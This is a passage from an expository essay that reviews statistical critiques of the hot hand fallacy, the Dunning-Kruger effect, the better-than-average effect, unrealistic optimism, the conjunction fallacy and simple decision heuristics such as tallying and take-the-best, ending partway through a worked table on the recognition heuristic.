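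Chance is a poor explanation for the positive results, despite the low power. The group test has a p-value of .008 in Miller and Sanjurjo's experiment and below .001 in the three-point contest. But when an experiment has little power, a result is likely to reach significance only if it overestimates the effect, which is a reason to distrust the largest figures. If a player's ability varies less within an hour than ability varies between NBA players, luck probably contributed to the 13 points at Cornell.

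### The same shooters six months later

Miller and Sanjurjo (2024), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, acknowledge that the case against the 1985 result rested largely on a single statistic and on a data set too small for judging individual players. They therefore applied several statistics to data from four controlled experiments, and retested their own players after six months. They report strong evidence of the hot hand in all four data sets and in the same individuals over time.

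Miller and Sanjurjo first described this experiment in a working paper, *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2014). The players belonged to a semi-professional team in Galicia, Spain. Each took 300 shots per session, about one every seven seconds, from a single spot where he made about half of them. Beforehand, the experimenters picked ten of the shots at random and sealed the list in an envelope, and the player earned €6 for each of those ten he made. Unlike the Cornell players, he didn't have to change position after each shot or bet on the result, either of which might break a rhythm.

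One player, RC, had the most extreme results in the first session, and teammates who had not watched it named him as the player most likely to get hot. Miller and Sanjurjo tested him again in extra sessions six months later. In the four that they analyzed, he made 69% of his shots after three or more hits (p = .009), compared with about 62% overall. Because Miller and Sanjurjo had singled him out before these sessions, this is better evidence than a low p-value for whichever of 26 players turned out to be the streakiest. His longest runs of hits were also unusually long (p = .037), although the share of his shots that followed three hits was unremarkable (p = .335). A player in the 1979 experiment made 71% of his shots after three or more hits over nine sessions (p = .0001).

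Among the players who stood out, hit rates rose by 8 to 40 percentage points after a streak of hits, but many other players shot worse after a streak. There is good evidence that a few people have a marked hot hand, and much weaker evidence that most people do.

The 2018 preprint of Miller and Sanjurjo's article was subtitled "Robust Evidence that Belief in the Hot Hand is Justified", which became "Robust Evidence from Controlled Settings" in 2024. The later subtitle is more accurate, because the shooting data show only that some belief in the hot hand is justified, not how much.

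### Streaks in real games

Molyneux (2017), writing on Gelman's blog, objects that experiments hardly bear on whether fans are wrong, because fans claim to see the hot hand in games. In a game, closer defense and harder shots can cancel out a hot player's better shooting, so his chance of scoring stays the same. A fan could then be right that the player is shooting better than usual but wrong that his next shot is more likely to go in.

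Miller and Sanjurjo reply that players would no longer be playing a real game if it were controlled tightly enough to isolate the hot hand. Even free throws, which nobody defends, are hard to study because a player takes so few that researchers must combine many games. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026), a review of sports statistics journals, describes a 2010 study by Jeremy Arkes in which making one free throw raised the chance of making the next by 2 to 3 percentage points. Miller and Sanjurjo examined seven NBA seasons and found that players' free throw percentage is 2 points higher in the second half of a season, so a hit is slightly more likely to come from a period when the next shot is also more likely to go in. That change alone would create a gap of only about 0.05 percentage points between shots after a hit and shots after a miss, but injuries, opponents and other differences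 between games could add to it. When they compared shots within the same game, the gap was one percentage point or less in most seasons and statistically significant in only one of the seven.

In *The Hot Hand in the Wild*, Pelechrinis and Winston (2020) tried to measure the difficulty of ordinary shots directly. They used camera-tracking data from two NBA seasons, with about 200,000 shots in each, and trained a neural network to estimate the chance that a shot would go in. The network took into account the distance to the basket, the nearest defender, the type of shot and how long the player had held the ball. They then simulated each player's shots as if earlier results made no difference, and compared the simulations with his actual results after one, two, three or four hits in a row.

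At every streak length, at least 24 of the 153 players with 1,000 or more shots had a significant hot hand, when chance would produce about eight. The average gain among these players rose from 1.5 points after one hit to 5.8 after four, though the larger figure may be inflated because a typical player had only about 33 shots after four straight hits. Across all 153 players, the average player did worse after consecutive hits than the difficulty of his shots predicted.

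These two findings are compatible, since a league can contain some streaky players and many who shoot worse after a few hits. Neither is easy to interpret. A player who is healthy one night and injured the next will look streaky in the combined data. Conversely, the model accounts for the nearest defender but not for a second one approaching, so it may underestimate the difficulty of a hot player's shots.

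*An evaluation of the hot-hand hypothesis in the NBA* (2025) reached a similar result with shot records from the 2014–15 season. It found almost no hot hand by the usual measures. After adjusting for shot difficulty, it found that players tend to shoot worse after making several difficult shots in a row. The two results are only partly independent, because Pelechrinis and Winston used the same season.

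More recent NBA data have not settled the question. Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From streaks to synergies*, analyzed six seasons up to 2024–25 but did not test whether individual scoring streaks exceed what chance would produce. They did test team streaks, and found that teams win 54.5% of their games after a win. They take this as a sign that winning is self-reinforcing because it is above 50%, but a league in which half the teams always have a 65% chance of winning and the other half a 35% chance would give the same figure without any momentum. Their other test is sounder because it compares each team's results with shuffled versions of the same season. Winning streaks of six games were about 15% more common than in the shuffled seasons, while losing streaks were not clearly more common.

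### What fans expect

In a survey for the 1985 paper, 100 basketball fans from Cornell and Stanford imagined a player who makes half of his shots. On average, they expected him to make 61% of his shots after a hit and 42% after a miss, a difference of 19 percentage points. They expected a player who makes 70% of his free throws to make 74% of his second shots after making the first and 66% after missing it, a difference of 8 percentage points.

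Simonsohn regards the free throws as strong evidence that people still overestimate the hot hand. Based on later studies with much more data, he puts the real difference at 0 to 2 points, so fans overestimate it at least fourfold. Streak selection bias can't explain the discrepancy, because pairs of free throws don't contain overlapping streaks. Miller and Sanjurjo reply that fans don't usually describe one made free throw as a hot hand, and that a single shot reveals little about a player's form. Simonsohn thinks this makes the test stricter, because fans would then be expecting a difference without good reason.

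He is right that the comparison uses the same units on both sides, which few other comparisons do. Its weakness is the survey. Ritzwoller and Romano point out that people often answer hypothetical questions inaccurately, and that the wording may have suggested to the fans that a hit should make a difference. The fans also weren't paid for correct answers.

### What bettors and teammates know

The Cornell players did have money at stake. Before each shot, the shooter and an observer each chose either a high bet, which won 5 cents on a hit and lost 4 on a miss, or a low bet, which won 2 cents or lost 1. If p is the chance of a hit, the high bet is worth 9p − 4 cents on average and the low bet 3p − 1, so the high bet is better whenever p is above one half.

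Shooters were much more likely to bet high after a hit. The last result had a correlation of .40 with the next bet but only .05 with the next result. An Israeli repetition with Olympic players gave .45 and .06. To show how extreme these betting correlations are, Simonsohn simulated a player who shoots like the least accurate man in the NBA after a miss and improves with each hit until, after three in a row, he shoots like the most accurate. The correlation between this player's successive shots is only .17.

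Miller and Sanjurjo object that bets are a poor guide to beliefs. Suppose a shooter thinks his chance is 50.1% after a hit and 49.9% after a miss, and always takes the better bet. The correlation between his last result and his next bet is then 1, although he believes the hot hand effect is tiny. The Cornell players were meant to make about half their shots, and at that rate a tiny change in belief can reverse a bet.

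Simonsohn doubts that people switch so sharply. In other experiments, they tend to predict an outcome about as often as they expect it to occur, which is itself a disputed bias. He also found equally strong correlations in players whose hit rates were far from 50%. That answers much of the objection, though a player who made a quarter of her shots may still have thought of herself as a 50% shooter having a bad day. The bets suggest that players expected too much streakiness, but can't show by how much.

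The same bets also contain evidence that the bettors could predict shots to some degree. The 1985 paper tested each bettor separately and concluded that they could not. When Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bettors' data, they found that players' shooting percentage was about 7 points higher when the bettor had predicted a hit than when the bettor had predicted a miss (p < .001). The bettors did not necessarily know how accurate their predictions were, and they had little reason to be careful, since at a 53% chance of a hit the high bet pays only 0.18 cents more on average than the low one.

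Teammates also seem to have some sense of who shoots better after a streak. Miller and Sanjurjo asked the Spanish players to rank one another by how much each man's shooting improves after three hits. The players had not seen the experiment, but their rankings had an average correlation of −.60 with the measured improvements. Rank 1 meant the largest expected gain, so a negative correlation indicates good prediction. As Ritzwoller and Romano observe, such rankings don't measure how large a gain the players expected. A player could rank his teammates perfectly and still overestimate how much each one improves.

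How people act in games is equally hard to convert into a measure of how strongly they believe in the hot hand. Players take harder shots after a few hits and opponents guard them more closely, which shows that both believe in it. If the average professional really does worse than expected after consecutive hits, taking harder shots looks like an overreaction. Underreaction is also possible, and Miller and Sanjurjo cite research on it by Daniel Stone and Jeremy Arkes, who studied hot and cold hands in college basketball.

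### An experiment that could settle it

Ritzwoller and Romano propose that an observer in a shooting experiment state the probability of a hit before every shot and receive a reward that depends on the result. Researchers could then compare the stated probabilities with the results of the same shots. If an observer who states probability r earns 1 − (1 − r)² dollars for a hit and 1 − r² for a miss, the best answer is the observer's real belief. If the payments were r and 1 − r instead, the best answer would always be 0 or 1.

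Researchers who compare forecasts with results would have to allow for streak selection bias. Otherwise, an observer who correctly forecasts a 50% chance before every shot by a steady shooter will seem to believe in a hot hand that isn't there. Researchers can avoid nearly all of this error by pooling the gaps between forecast and result across all players before averaging. Differences in ability would not distort the pooled average, because an accurate forecast already accounts for each player's ability.

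The experiment would also have to be large. Even with 10,000 shots, the standard error of the difference between shooting percentages after three hits and after three misses is about 2 percentage points, which is barely small enough to distinguish a real effect of 4 points from a believed effect of 8. Collecting the same kind of forecasts during games would answer Molyneux's objection. It would not require a model of the defense, because each forecast would be compared with the result of the same shot.

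## Overconfidence, optimism and conjunction errors as products of measurement

Streak selection bias made basketball players with a constant chance of scoring look less likely to score after a few hits in a row. Other statistical artifacts can make people who judge themselves sensibly look overconfident or unrealistically optimistic.

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three kinds of overconfidence, which they call overestimation (thinking you did better than you did), overplacement (ranking yourself too high relative to others) and overprecision (being too sure that your beliefs are accurate). On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores but wrongly believe they did better than others. Evidence of one kind of overconfidence is therefore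 poor evidence of another.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who perform badly to overrate their performance the most. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) recounts how Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell undergraduates on humor, logical reasoning and grammar, asked them how well they had done, and sorted them into quarters by score. Students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high, while those in the top quarter slightly underrated themselves. In their 1999 paper, Kruger and Dunning argued that weak students do badly and also fail to realize it, because the skills they lack are the ones they would need to recognize a bad answer.

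Much of this pattern would appear even if weak students judged themselves as accurately as strong ones. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one are usually less extreme on the other. This is *regression to the mean*, which Francis Galton described in 1886 after finding that the children of very tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents.

Suppose test scores and self-ratings both follow bell curves, their correlation is 0.3, and people rate themselves accurately on average. The bottom quarter scores an average of 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, so its self-ratings average only 0.3 × 1.27, or 0.38, standard deviations below the mean. Converting each rating to a percentile and then averaging puts the group near the 39th percentile. By the same calculation, the top quarter rates itself near the 61st. The two groups' actual test-score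 percentiles average 12.5 and 87.5, so weak students seem to overrate themselves by about 27 points and strong students to underrate themselves by as much.

The Cornell results were less symmetrical than this. The psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller explained the difference by adding a general tendency for people to rate themselves too high. If both groups in the example rated themselves 23 points higher, the bottom quarter would place itself at the 62nd percentile, as it did at Cornell, and the top quarter would place itself at the 84th, close to its actual rank.

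Part of the mismatch between scores and self-ratings comes from luck in the test. Some students score in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, so a self-rating that looks inflated next to that score may describe their skill accurately. *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* points out that such measurement error can make low scorers look more overconfident even if skill and overconfidence are unrelated. Students' uncertainty about their rank also contributes to the mismatch. A student with no idea how the others did can reasonably guess the 50th percentile, which is too high for weak students and too low for strong ones.

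Researchers can remove the effect of luck by measuring skill separately. *Skill and self-knowledge* describes an experiment that used one block of trials to measure skill and another to measure errors in self-estimates. Less skilled people still overrated themselves more, with a rank correlation between skill and error of −0.57 for ratings relative to others and −0.43 for absolute ones. A path analysis, which divides a correlation among its possible sources, attributed nearly all of these correlations to the performance scores. Differences in people's insight into their own performance either contributed essentially nothing or slightly weakened the pattern, which is direct evidence against the double burden.

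If weak performers have less insight into their ability, their self-ratings should also scatter more widely than those of strong performers, and the line relating ratings to scores should bend. Magnus and Peresetsky report that Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested for both in a sample from the general public and found much less evidence of the effect than Kruger and Dunning had. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reached a similar conclusion for creative ability.

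Magnus and Peresetsky call the whole effect a statistical artifact. Halfway through an exam, they asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their grades out of 100, and offered a bonus point for predictions within three points of the actual grade. Their model treats each prediction as the actual grade plus random error, but keeps it between 0 and 100. A student heading for 95 can guess at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low, so the limits pull average predictions toward the middle.

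One version of Magnus and Peresetsky's curve fits the averages almost perfectly, but it assumes errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, when the students' actual figure was 13. When they estimated the model from the individual predictions, they also got about 13, and the resulting curve fitted weak students well but strong students less well, which they attribute to the small number of high grades. Even so, the near-perfect curve is weak evidence that the limits of the scale explain the whole pattern.

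Defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect have better evidence than the original graph. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites two of the 1999 studies, and later work by Dunning, Kruger and colleagues, as evidence against explaining the effect by regression to the mean. In one of the 1999 studies, some students were trained in logic, and the weak ones then lowered their estimates of how they had done on an earlier test. Regression to the mean does not explain why training would have that effect.

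An experiment on a different question also provides some support. In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) gave 74 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates a five-question practice quiz and asked how likely they were to finish in the top half on a longer quiz. The 31 students with perfect practice scores put their chances at 71% on average, and 71% of them succeeded. The 36 students who got three or four practice questions right gave nearly the same answer, 68% or 69%, but only about 40% of them succeeded. Bad luck on a single test can't explain the gap, because the researchers grouped students by one quiz and checked their predictions against another. However, the sample was small and the quiz was easy.

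The evidence for the Dunning-Kruger effect is therefore much weaker than its fame suggests. Weak performers do overrate themselves in many studies, but the usual graph can't show that they have less insight than other people. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute how to interpret and measure the effect. Some recent writers go beyond the original claim. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), a paper on AI tutors, cites the Cornell figures and concludes that the students least able to learn effectively are the most confident. But weak and strong performers at Cornell rated themselves almost the same, and regression to the mean would make weak performers less confident than strong ones.

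### The better-than-average effect

Most people rate themselves above average at everyday skills. *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) discusses a study by Ola Svenson in which 77% of Swedish participants considered themselves safer drivers than the median. Only half of drivers can be in the safer half, so at least 27% seem to have been wrong about themselves.

Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, show that this doesn't follow. Suppose that a third of drivers are poor, a third are average and a third are good, and that their chances of having an accident in a year are 47/80, 9/16 and 1/20. At first, nobody knows which type they are. The share who get through the year without an accident is the average of 33/80, 7/16 and 19/20, which is 60%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that one of these drivers is good is:

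(19/20) ÷ (33/80 + 7/16 + 19/20) = 53%

So 60% of drivers can each correctly say that they are probably in the top third. The other 40%, who had accidents, should put their own chance at about 4%. Averaged over all drivers, the chance is 0.6 × 53% + 0.4 × 4%, or one third, so nobody has made a mistake. The majority looks overconfident only because counting the drivers who think they are probably in the top third leaves out how unsure they are.

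Benoît and colleagues describe three tests that can detect a real error. Let x be the share of people who think their probability of being in the top fraction y of the population is at least q, where y is less than q.

1. The product q × x can't exceed y. If people's beliefs are right on average, at least q × x of the population really is in the top y, and there is no room for more.
2. Among the people who hold this belief, at least a fraction q must turn out to be in the top y.
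3. If everyone states a probability of being in the top y, the average must equal y.

Almost any majority who think they are probably in the top half can pass the first test, because q is barely above 50%. The answers of Svenson's American participants are harder to explain as rational, because 82.5% placed themselves in the top 30% for driving skill. If they meant that they had at least an even chance of belonging there, q × x is 41%, well above 30%. But Svenson didn't ask how sure they were and had no way of rewarding them for being right.

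To avoid these problems, Benoît and colleagues offered 129 people at Carnegie Mellon a choice of bets before a quiz. In one choice, they could win $10 either by scoring in the top half or by drawing a blue chip from a bag where half the chips were blue. As in earlier studies, most people, 74%, bet on themselves. But 22% of those who did preferred the bag when it offered a 60% chance of winning, which suggests that many people who rate themselves above the median aren't very sure of it.

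In another choice, 52% of participants bet on finishing in the top 30% rather than on an even chance with the bag. This is within the 60% limit of the first test but fails the second, because at least half of the people who made this bet should have finished in the top 30%, and only 33% did. Rational beliefs would produce a shortfall this large less than 1% of the time.

The experiment with the 74 undergraduates applied the third test. The payment rule rewarded honest answers. A computer picked a random percentage, and if a student's stated probability of finishing in the top half was higher, the student won $10 for finishing there. Otherwise, the student won $10 with the probability the computer had picked. The average stated probability should have been 50%, or at most 52% because of rounding, but it was 67%.

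People may overstate their chances in such experiments because they prefer bets that depend on their own ability. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022) find in *Belief Elicitation When More than Money Matters* that people report beliefs 18% higher than their true ones under this method to gain control. Adjusting the 67% average for this gives 57%, so a smaller excess would remain. Participants could also have misunderstood how well a short quiz measures ability. If luck largely determined the scores, people with accurate views of their ability would still fail the second test.

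Results from other studies that meet the stricter standard are mixed. Benoît and colleagues count two that found overplacement and two that did not, and say it is still unclear how common and how large it is. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) repeated a 2005 study in which most participants had preferred a lottery to a bet on their own performance when the test was hard and real money was at stake. This time, nearly three quarters preferred the performance bet, but that doesn't settle the matter. As Protte acknowledges, such a result may show only apparent overconfidence, and some participants said they chose the test because they wanted control.

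Most of the original evidence for the better-than-average effect no longer supports it, because surveys that count how many people rank themselves above the median can't show that people are mistaken. There is better support for the narrower claim that people rank themselves too high on some easy tasks. This objection doesn't apply to overprecision, which is excessive certainty about a fact or forecast, because overprecision doesn't depend on a comparison with other people.

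### Unrealistic optimism

People also tend to say that bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others. Studies of this tendency usually ask participants to compare their own risk of, say, a disease with the average person's. If participants rate their risk as below average overall, researchers conclude that the group is too optimistic, since its real average risk can't be lower than average.

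Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that unbiased people can also appear too optimistic about their risks. Suppose 5% of people will get a disease, and everyone already knows whether they will. The healthy 95% correctly put their risk 5 percentage points below average, and the other 5% put theirs 95 points above it. Averaged over the whole group, these differences cancel out. But many studies use a scale such as −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). If the healthy people answer −1 and the others answer +3, the average is −0.8. The group looks optimistic, although everyone answered sensibly, because the scale caps the larger difference at +3.

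Small samples add to the problem. In a group of 20 people, the chance that nobody will get the disease is 36%, and the chance that more than one person will is 26%. A typical small study therefore includes too few of the people who ought to rate their risk as high. Harris and Hahn also argued that people overestimate how common rare events are. If participants judge their own risks correctly, at 5% on average, but think that 10% of people get the disease, they will again seem optimistic, even though their error is about other people's risk.

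As *Unrealistic comparative optimism* explains, these mechanisms all predict more apparent optimism about rarer misfortunes, which is what past studies had found. They also predict that people should look pessimistic about rare good events, since most people won't experience them, whereas a real optimistic bias should make people think they are luckier than others. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* looked for a bias driven by what people want to be true and did not find one. Together with the statistical argument, this result makes the comparison surveys weak evidence of optimism.

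Defenders, notably the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues, now rely more on evidence about how people change their minds. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates her own risk of an event, learns how common it is, and then estimates her risk again. According to *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, people revise their estimates more after news that is better than expected than after news that is worse, and this imbalance creates and maintains unrealistic optimism.

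Such experiments can also misclassify news. Suppose a woman thinks that 30% of people will be burgled. She believes her quiet street halves the odds, so she puts her own risk at 18%. She then learns that the true rate is 20%, which is good news, and the same reasoning lowers her estimate to 11%. But an experimenter who compares the 20% with her original 18% will record bad news and conclude that she moved in the wrong direction. The opposite mistake can occur with someone whose risk is above average. For most rare misfortunes, however, a few people at high risk raise the average, so most people are below it. The first mistake will then be more common, and people will seem to resist bad news.

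Researchers can avoid this mistake by first asking participants how common they think the event is. They can also test neutral events, about which nobody has reason to be optimistic. In 2022, Burton and colleagues reported the same imbalance for these events, which suggested that it came from the method. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failed attempt to reproduce that finding. It also cites studies in which people gave more weight to good news about positive events, such as the chance of winning a grant. Those studies are the stronger reply, because misclassification of rare good events should make people look pessimistic. Whether people are unrealistically optimistic therefore remains an open question, which the surveys that made the idea famous can't settle.

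### The Linda problem

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants ranked several statements about her by probability. In some versions, more than 80% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". This ranking is called the *conjunction fallacy* because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first statement can't be more probable than the second. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that participants judged probability by resemblance, or representativeness, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

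Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow probability theory but make random errors when they consult their memories. In their model, a person judges the probability of an event by counting how many remembered episodes include it. Each episode has a small chance d of being misread, either as including the event when it doesn't or the reverse. If the true proportion is P, the person correctly counts (1 − d) × P of the episodes and wrongly counts d × (1 − P) of them, so the average estimate is:

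mean estimate = (1 − 2d)P + d

With d at 10%, a true probability of 5% produces an average estimate of 14%, and 95% produces 86%, while 50% stays at 50%. Random errors therefore bias estimates toward 50%, which matches people's well-known reluctance to give extreme probabilities. The model also explains why people's estimates for several mutually exclusive possibilities often add up to more than their estimate that any one of them will happen. Each of the n estimates includes its own +d, while the combined estimate includes only one, so the total exceeds the combined estimate by (n − 1) × d.

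The conjunction fallacy arises because each estimate also varies around its average. Suppose a person has 100 relevant memories, d is 10%, and the true probabilities are 5% for "bank teller" and 4% for "feminist bank teller". The person will estimate a higher probability for "feminist bank teller" about 38% of the time. If the true probabilities were 30% and 10%, this would almost never happen. In line with the model, people commit the fallacy more often when one part of the conjunction is unlikely, the other is likely, and the two tend to occur together.

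To test the model, Costello and Watts looked for a combination of estimates in which the noise would cancel. For any events A and B, probability theory requires that:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If the true probabilities are 30%, 60%, 20% and 70%, and d is 10%, the average estimates are 34%, 58%, 26% and 66%. All four are wrong, but 34 + 58 still equals 26 + 66. Costello and Watts report that people's individual estimates were biased, but that subtracting the second pair from the first gave an average very close to zero. Other combinations should leave exactly one d uncancelled, and these were all biased by about the same amount. There would be no reason to expect these regularities if people used rough rules that ignore probability theory.

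However, the averages can't establish that faulty memory is the cause. Someone with a perfect memory who adds one imaginary rainy day and one imaginary dry day to a five-day weather record will give estimates that average (5P + 1)/7, the same line as in the noise model with d equal to 1/7. The cancellation also fits other theories. *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* (Costello, Watts and Fisher, 2018) compares the noise model with a model based on the mathematics of quantum theory, which also predicts that people's estimates will agree with some rules of probability.

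The Linda problem is difficult for the noise model to explain. If all estimates are equally noisy, people should rate the conjunction as more likely at most half the time, well short of the observed 80%. Costello and Watts reply that the original problem exaggerates the fallacy. Some participants may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", for example. Rates are 10% to 50% in experiments that use bets or rule out this reading, and 20% to 40% in those that ask how many women like Linda fit each description.

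*First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* (2019) objects that noise can produce the fallacy only for extremely likely or unlikely events, while people commit it more widely. That isn't quite right, because chance can reverse any two estimates whose true values are close. A bigger difficulty for the noise account is that Tversky and Kahneman also showed the two statements to separate groups, and the feminist bank teller still ranked higher on average. Equal noise can't reverse an average. Costello and Watts mention that conjunctions could be noisier than single events, which would allow such a reversal for unlikely events. But if the noise is d for single events and a larger d′ for both "and" and "or", the average of the four-part sum becomes 2(d′ − d) × (P(A) + P(B) − 1), which is zero only when the two probabilities add up to 100%.

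The conjunction fallacy is still the most secure of the four labels. The wording probably accounts for much of the 80% rate, but a substantial minority of people make the error even in careful experiments, and it breaks a rule that nobody disputes. The original explanation, representativeness, is less secure because it doesn't apply to some of the studies that Costello and Watts cite. In these, people committed the fallacy about imaginary aliens, for whom they had no stereotype, and about pairs of unrelated people, such as Bob being a bank teller and Linda being a feminist. If equal noise is the cause, the average of many independent estimates from the same person should be higher for "bank teller" than for "feminist bank teller", but averaging wouldn't correct the error in a person who judges by resemblance.

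## When simple rules predict better than full information

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that a person who ignores part of the evidence can predict more accurately than someone who uses all of it, even if gathering and processing the evidence takes no time or effort. Psychologists had long assumed that judging by simple rules saves effort but reduces accuracy. If Gigerenzer and Brighton are right, researchers can't conclude that someone has made a mistake just because that person ignored relevant information.

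### Why fixed weights can win

A *cue* is a piece of information that helps predict something, as the number of bedrooms helps predict the price of a house. Multiple linear regression gives each cue the weight that best fits past cases. *Tallying* gives every cue the same weight and counts how many favor each option. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that equal weights often predict about as well as regression weights, and sometimes better. When Dawes presented the results at conferences, distinguished colleagues told him they were impossible. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* calls a model "improper" if its weights are not the optimal ones.

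The results follow from a standard formula for the average squared error of a prediction:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias and variance here describe a method's predictions over all the samples it might have learned from, and noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A flexible method can match almost any pattern, which keeps its bias low, but it also fits chance patterns in the sample, which raises its variance.

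Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate how simpler models can predict better with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 observations. More complex curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple one (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the temperatures on other days. They also invented a climate whose true curve had degree 3. There, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true one.

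The same thing can happen with weights. Suppose five uncorrelated cues, each with a standard deviation of 1, have true weights of 1.4, 1.2, 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the noise has a variance of 8. A rule that gives each cue a weight of 1 estimates nothing, so its variance is zero. Its squared bias is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0² + 0.2² + 0.4², or 0.4. Regression has no bias, but its variance is roughly the number of cues times the noise variance, divided by the number of past cases, which is 40/n:

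| Past cases (n) | Error of regression | Error of equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 + 1.0 = 9.0 | 8 + 0.4 = 8.4 |
| 100 | 8 + 0.4 = 8.4 | 8 + 0.4 = 8.4 |
| 400 | 8 + 0.1 = 8.1 | 8 + 0.4 = 8.4 |

Equal weights predict better than regression with fewer than about 100 cases, and regression predicts better with more. Doubling the noise would double that threshold, while larger differences among the true weights would lower it. Early studies of real data found a similar pattern. Tallying did well when the cues together explained no more than half of the variation in the outcome, when there were ten or fewer cases per cue, and when the cues were correlated.

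### Take-the-best

Take-the-best simplifies further by ignoring most of the cues. It is a rule for judging which of two objects ranks higher on some quantity, using cues with yes-or-no values:

1. Look up the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid. A cue's *validity* is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs it can tell apart.
2. Stop at the first cue that is positive for one object and not for the other.
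3. Choose the object with the positive value.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (2008) gives the motto of one simple rule as "Take The Best, ignore the rest." Suppose a person uses this rule to judge which of two German cities has more people. The best cue might be whether a city has ever hosted an exposition, with a validity of 91%, followed by whether it has a soccer team in the top league, with 87%. If neither city has hosted an exposition and only one has a team, the person picks the city with the team, even if every remaining cue favors the other.

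In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best, tallying and regression on 20 data sets, on topics such as high school dropout rates, house prices and how long mammals sleep. They used *cross-validation*, fitting each method to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Regression fitted the known cases best but predicted the new ones worst, averaging 68% correct, compared with 71% for take-the-best and 69% for tallying. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two used 7.7.

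A lead of three percentage points is small, but experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression. The contest favored simple rules in one respect, because the researchers had reduced every measurement to above or below the median, so regression could not use the difference between a slightly large house and a huge one. The result also depends on the amount of data. Parpart, Jones and Love reanalyzed the house prices in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* and found that take-the-best beat regression after training on 20 pairs of houses but lost to it after training on 100.

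In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues used the German cities to compare take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods, which can be stronger competitors than regression. Take-the-best was at least as accurate as these methods when the training data covered up to 40% of the cities, and less accurate with more. But the test included the cities used for training, which rewards a method for fitting those cities too closely. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that when Brighton tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best was the most accurate at every sample size.

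To find out why, they compared take-the-best with a variant that allows for overlap between cues by recalculating each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. The variant always fits known data at least as well, but it predicted worse on the German cities because it had to estimate more from fewer pairs. They also tested both methods in two artificial environments. The variant predicted better in one of them, even though take-the-best had no bias there, and variance accounted for almost the whole difference in both.

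### Matching the rule to the environment

Such results are the main evidence for ecological rationality, the view that a rule is good or bad only in relation to an environment. In some environments, ignoring cues does not reduce accuracy. For example, if four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later cues combined can never outweigh an earlier one, so take-the-best makes the same choices as a model that adds up all four. In other environments, take-the-best discards useful information but avoids estimation errors that would reduce accuracy more.

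Investment may be an environment of the second kind. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to divide money among assets optimally, but he split his own retirement savings equally among the available options. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues tested this equal split against 14 optimizing models on seven investment problems. Each month, the models used the previous ten years of stock data to choose a portfolio for the next month. The equal split came first on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another, and no model consistently earned more. In retailing, experienced managers assume that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months is gone, and this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a complex statistical model did. Gigerenzer and Brighton chose these examples to support their case, so the examples show that simple rules can outperform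 complex models in practice, but not how often they do.

### The recognition heuristic

In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer propose the *recognition heuristic*, a rule that relies on ignorance. A person who recognizes only one of two objects infers that it has the higher value. They asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. About half of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, which was a useful clue because newspapers mention large cities more often than small ones.

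A dozen people prove little, but the arithmetic shows how such a result could arise. Suppose a person recognizes n of N cities and must choose the larger city in every possible pair. The *recognition validity*, α, is the chance that a recognized city is larger than an unrecognized one. The *knowledge validity*, β, is the chance of a correct answer when the person recognizes both cities. If the person guesses when neither is familiar, the expected share of correct answers is:

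[α × n(N − n) + β × n(n − 1)/2 + ½ × (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2] ÷ [N(N − 1)/2]

Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine three Parisian sisters who take a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest recognizes none of them, the middle sister recognizes 50 and the eldest all 100. With α at 80% and β at 60%, the middle sister's expected results are:

| Cities she recognizes in a pair | Number of pairs | Chance of a correct answer | Correct answers |
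|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,500 | 80% | 2,000 |
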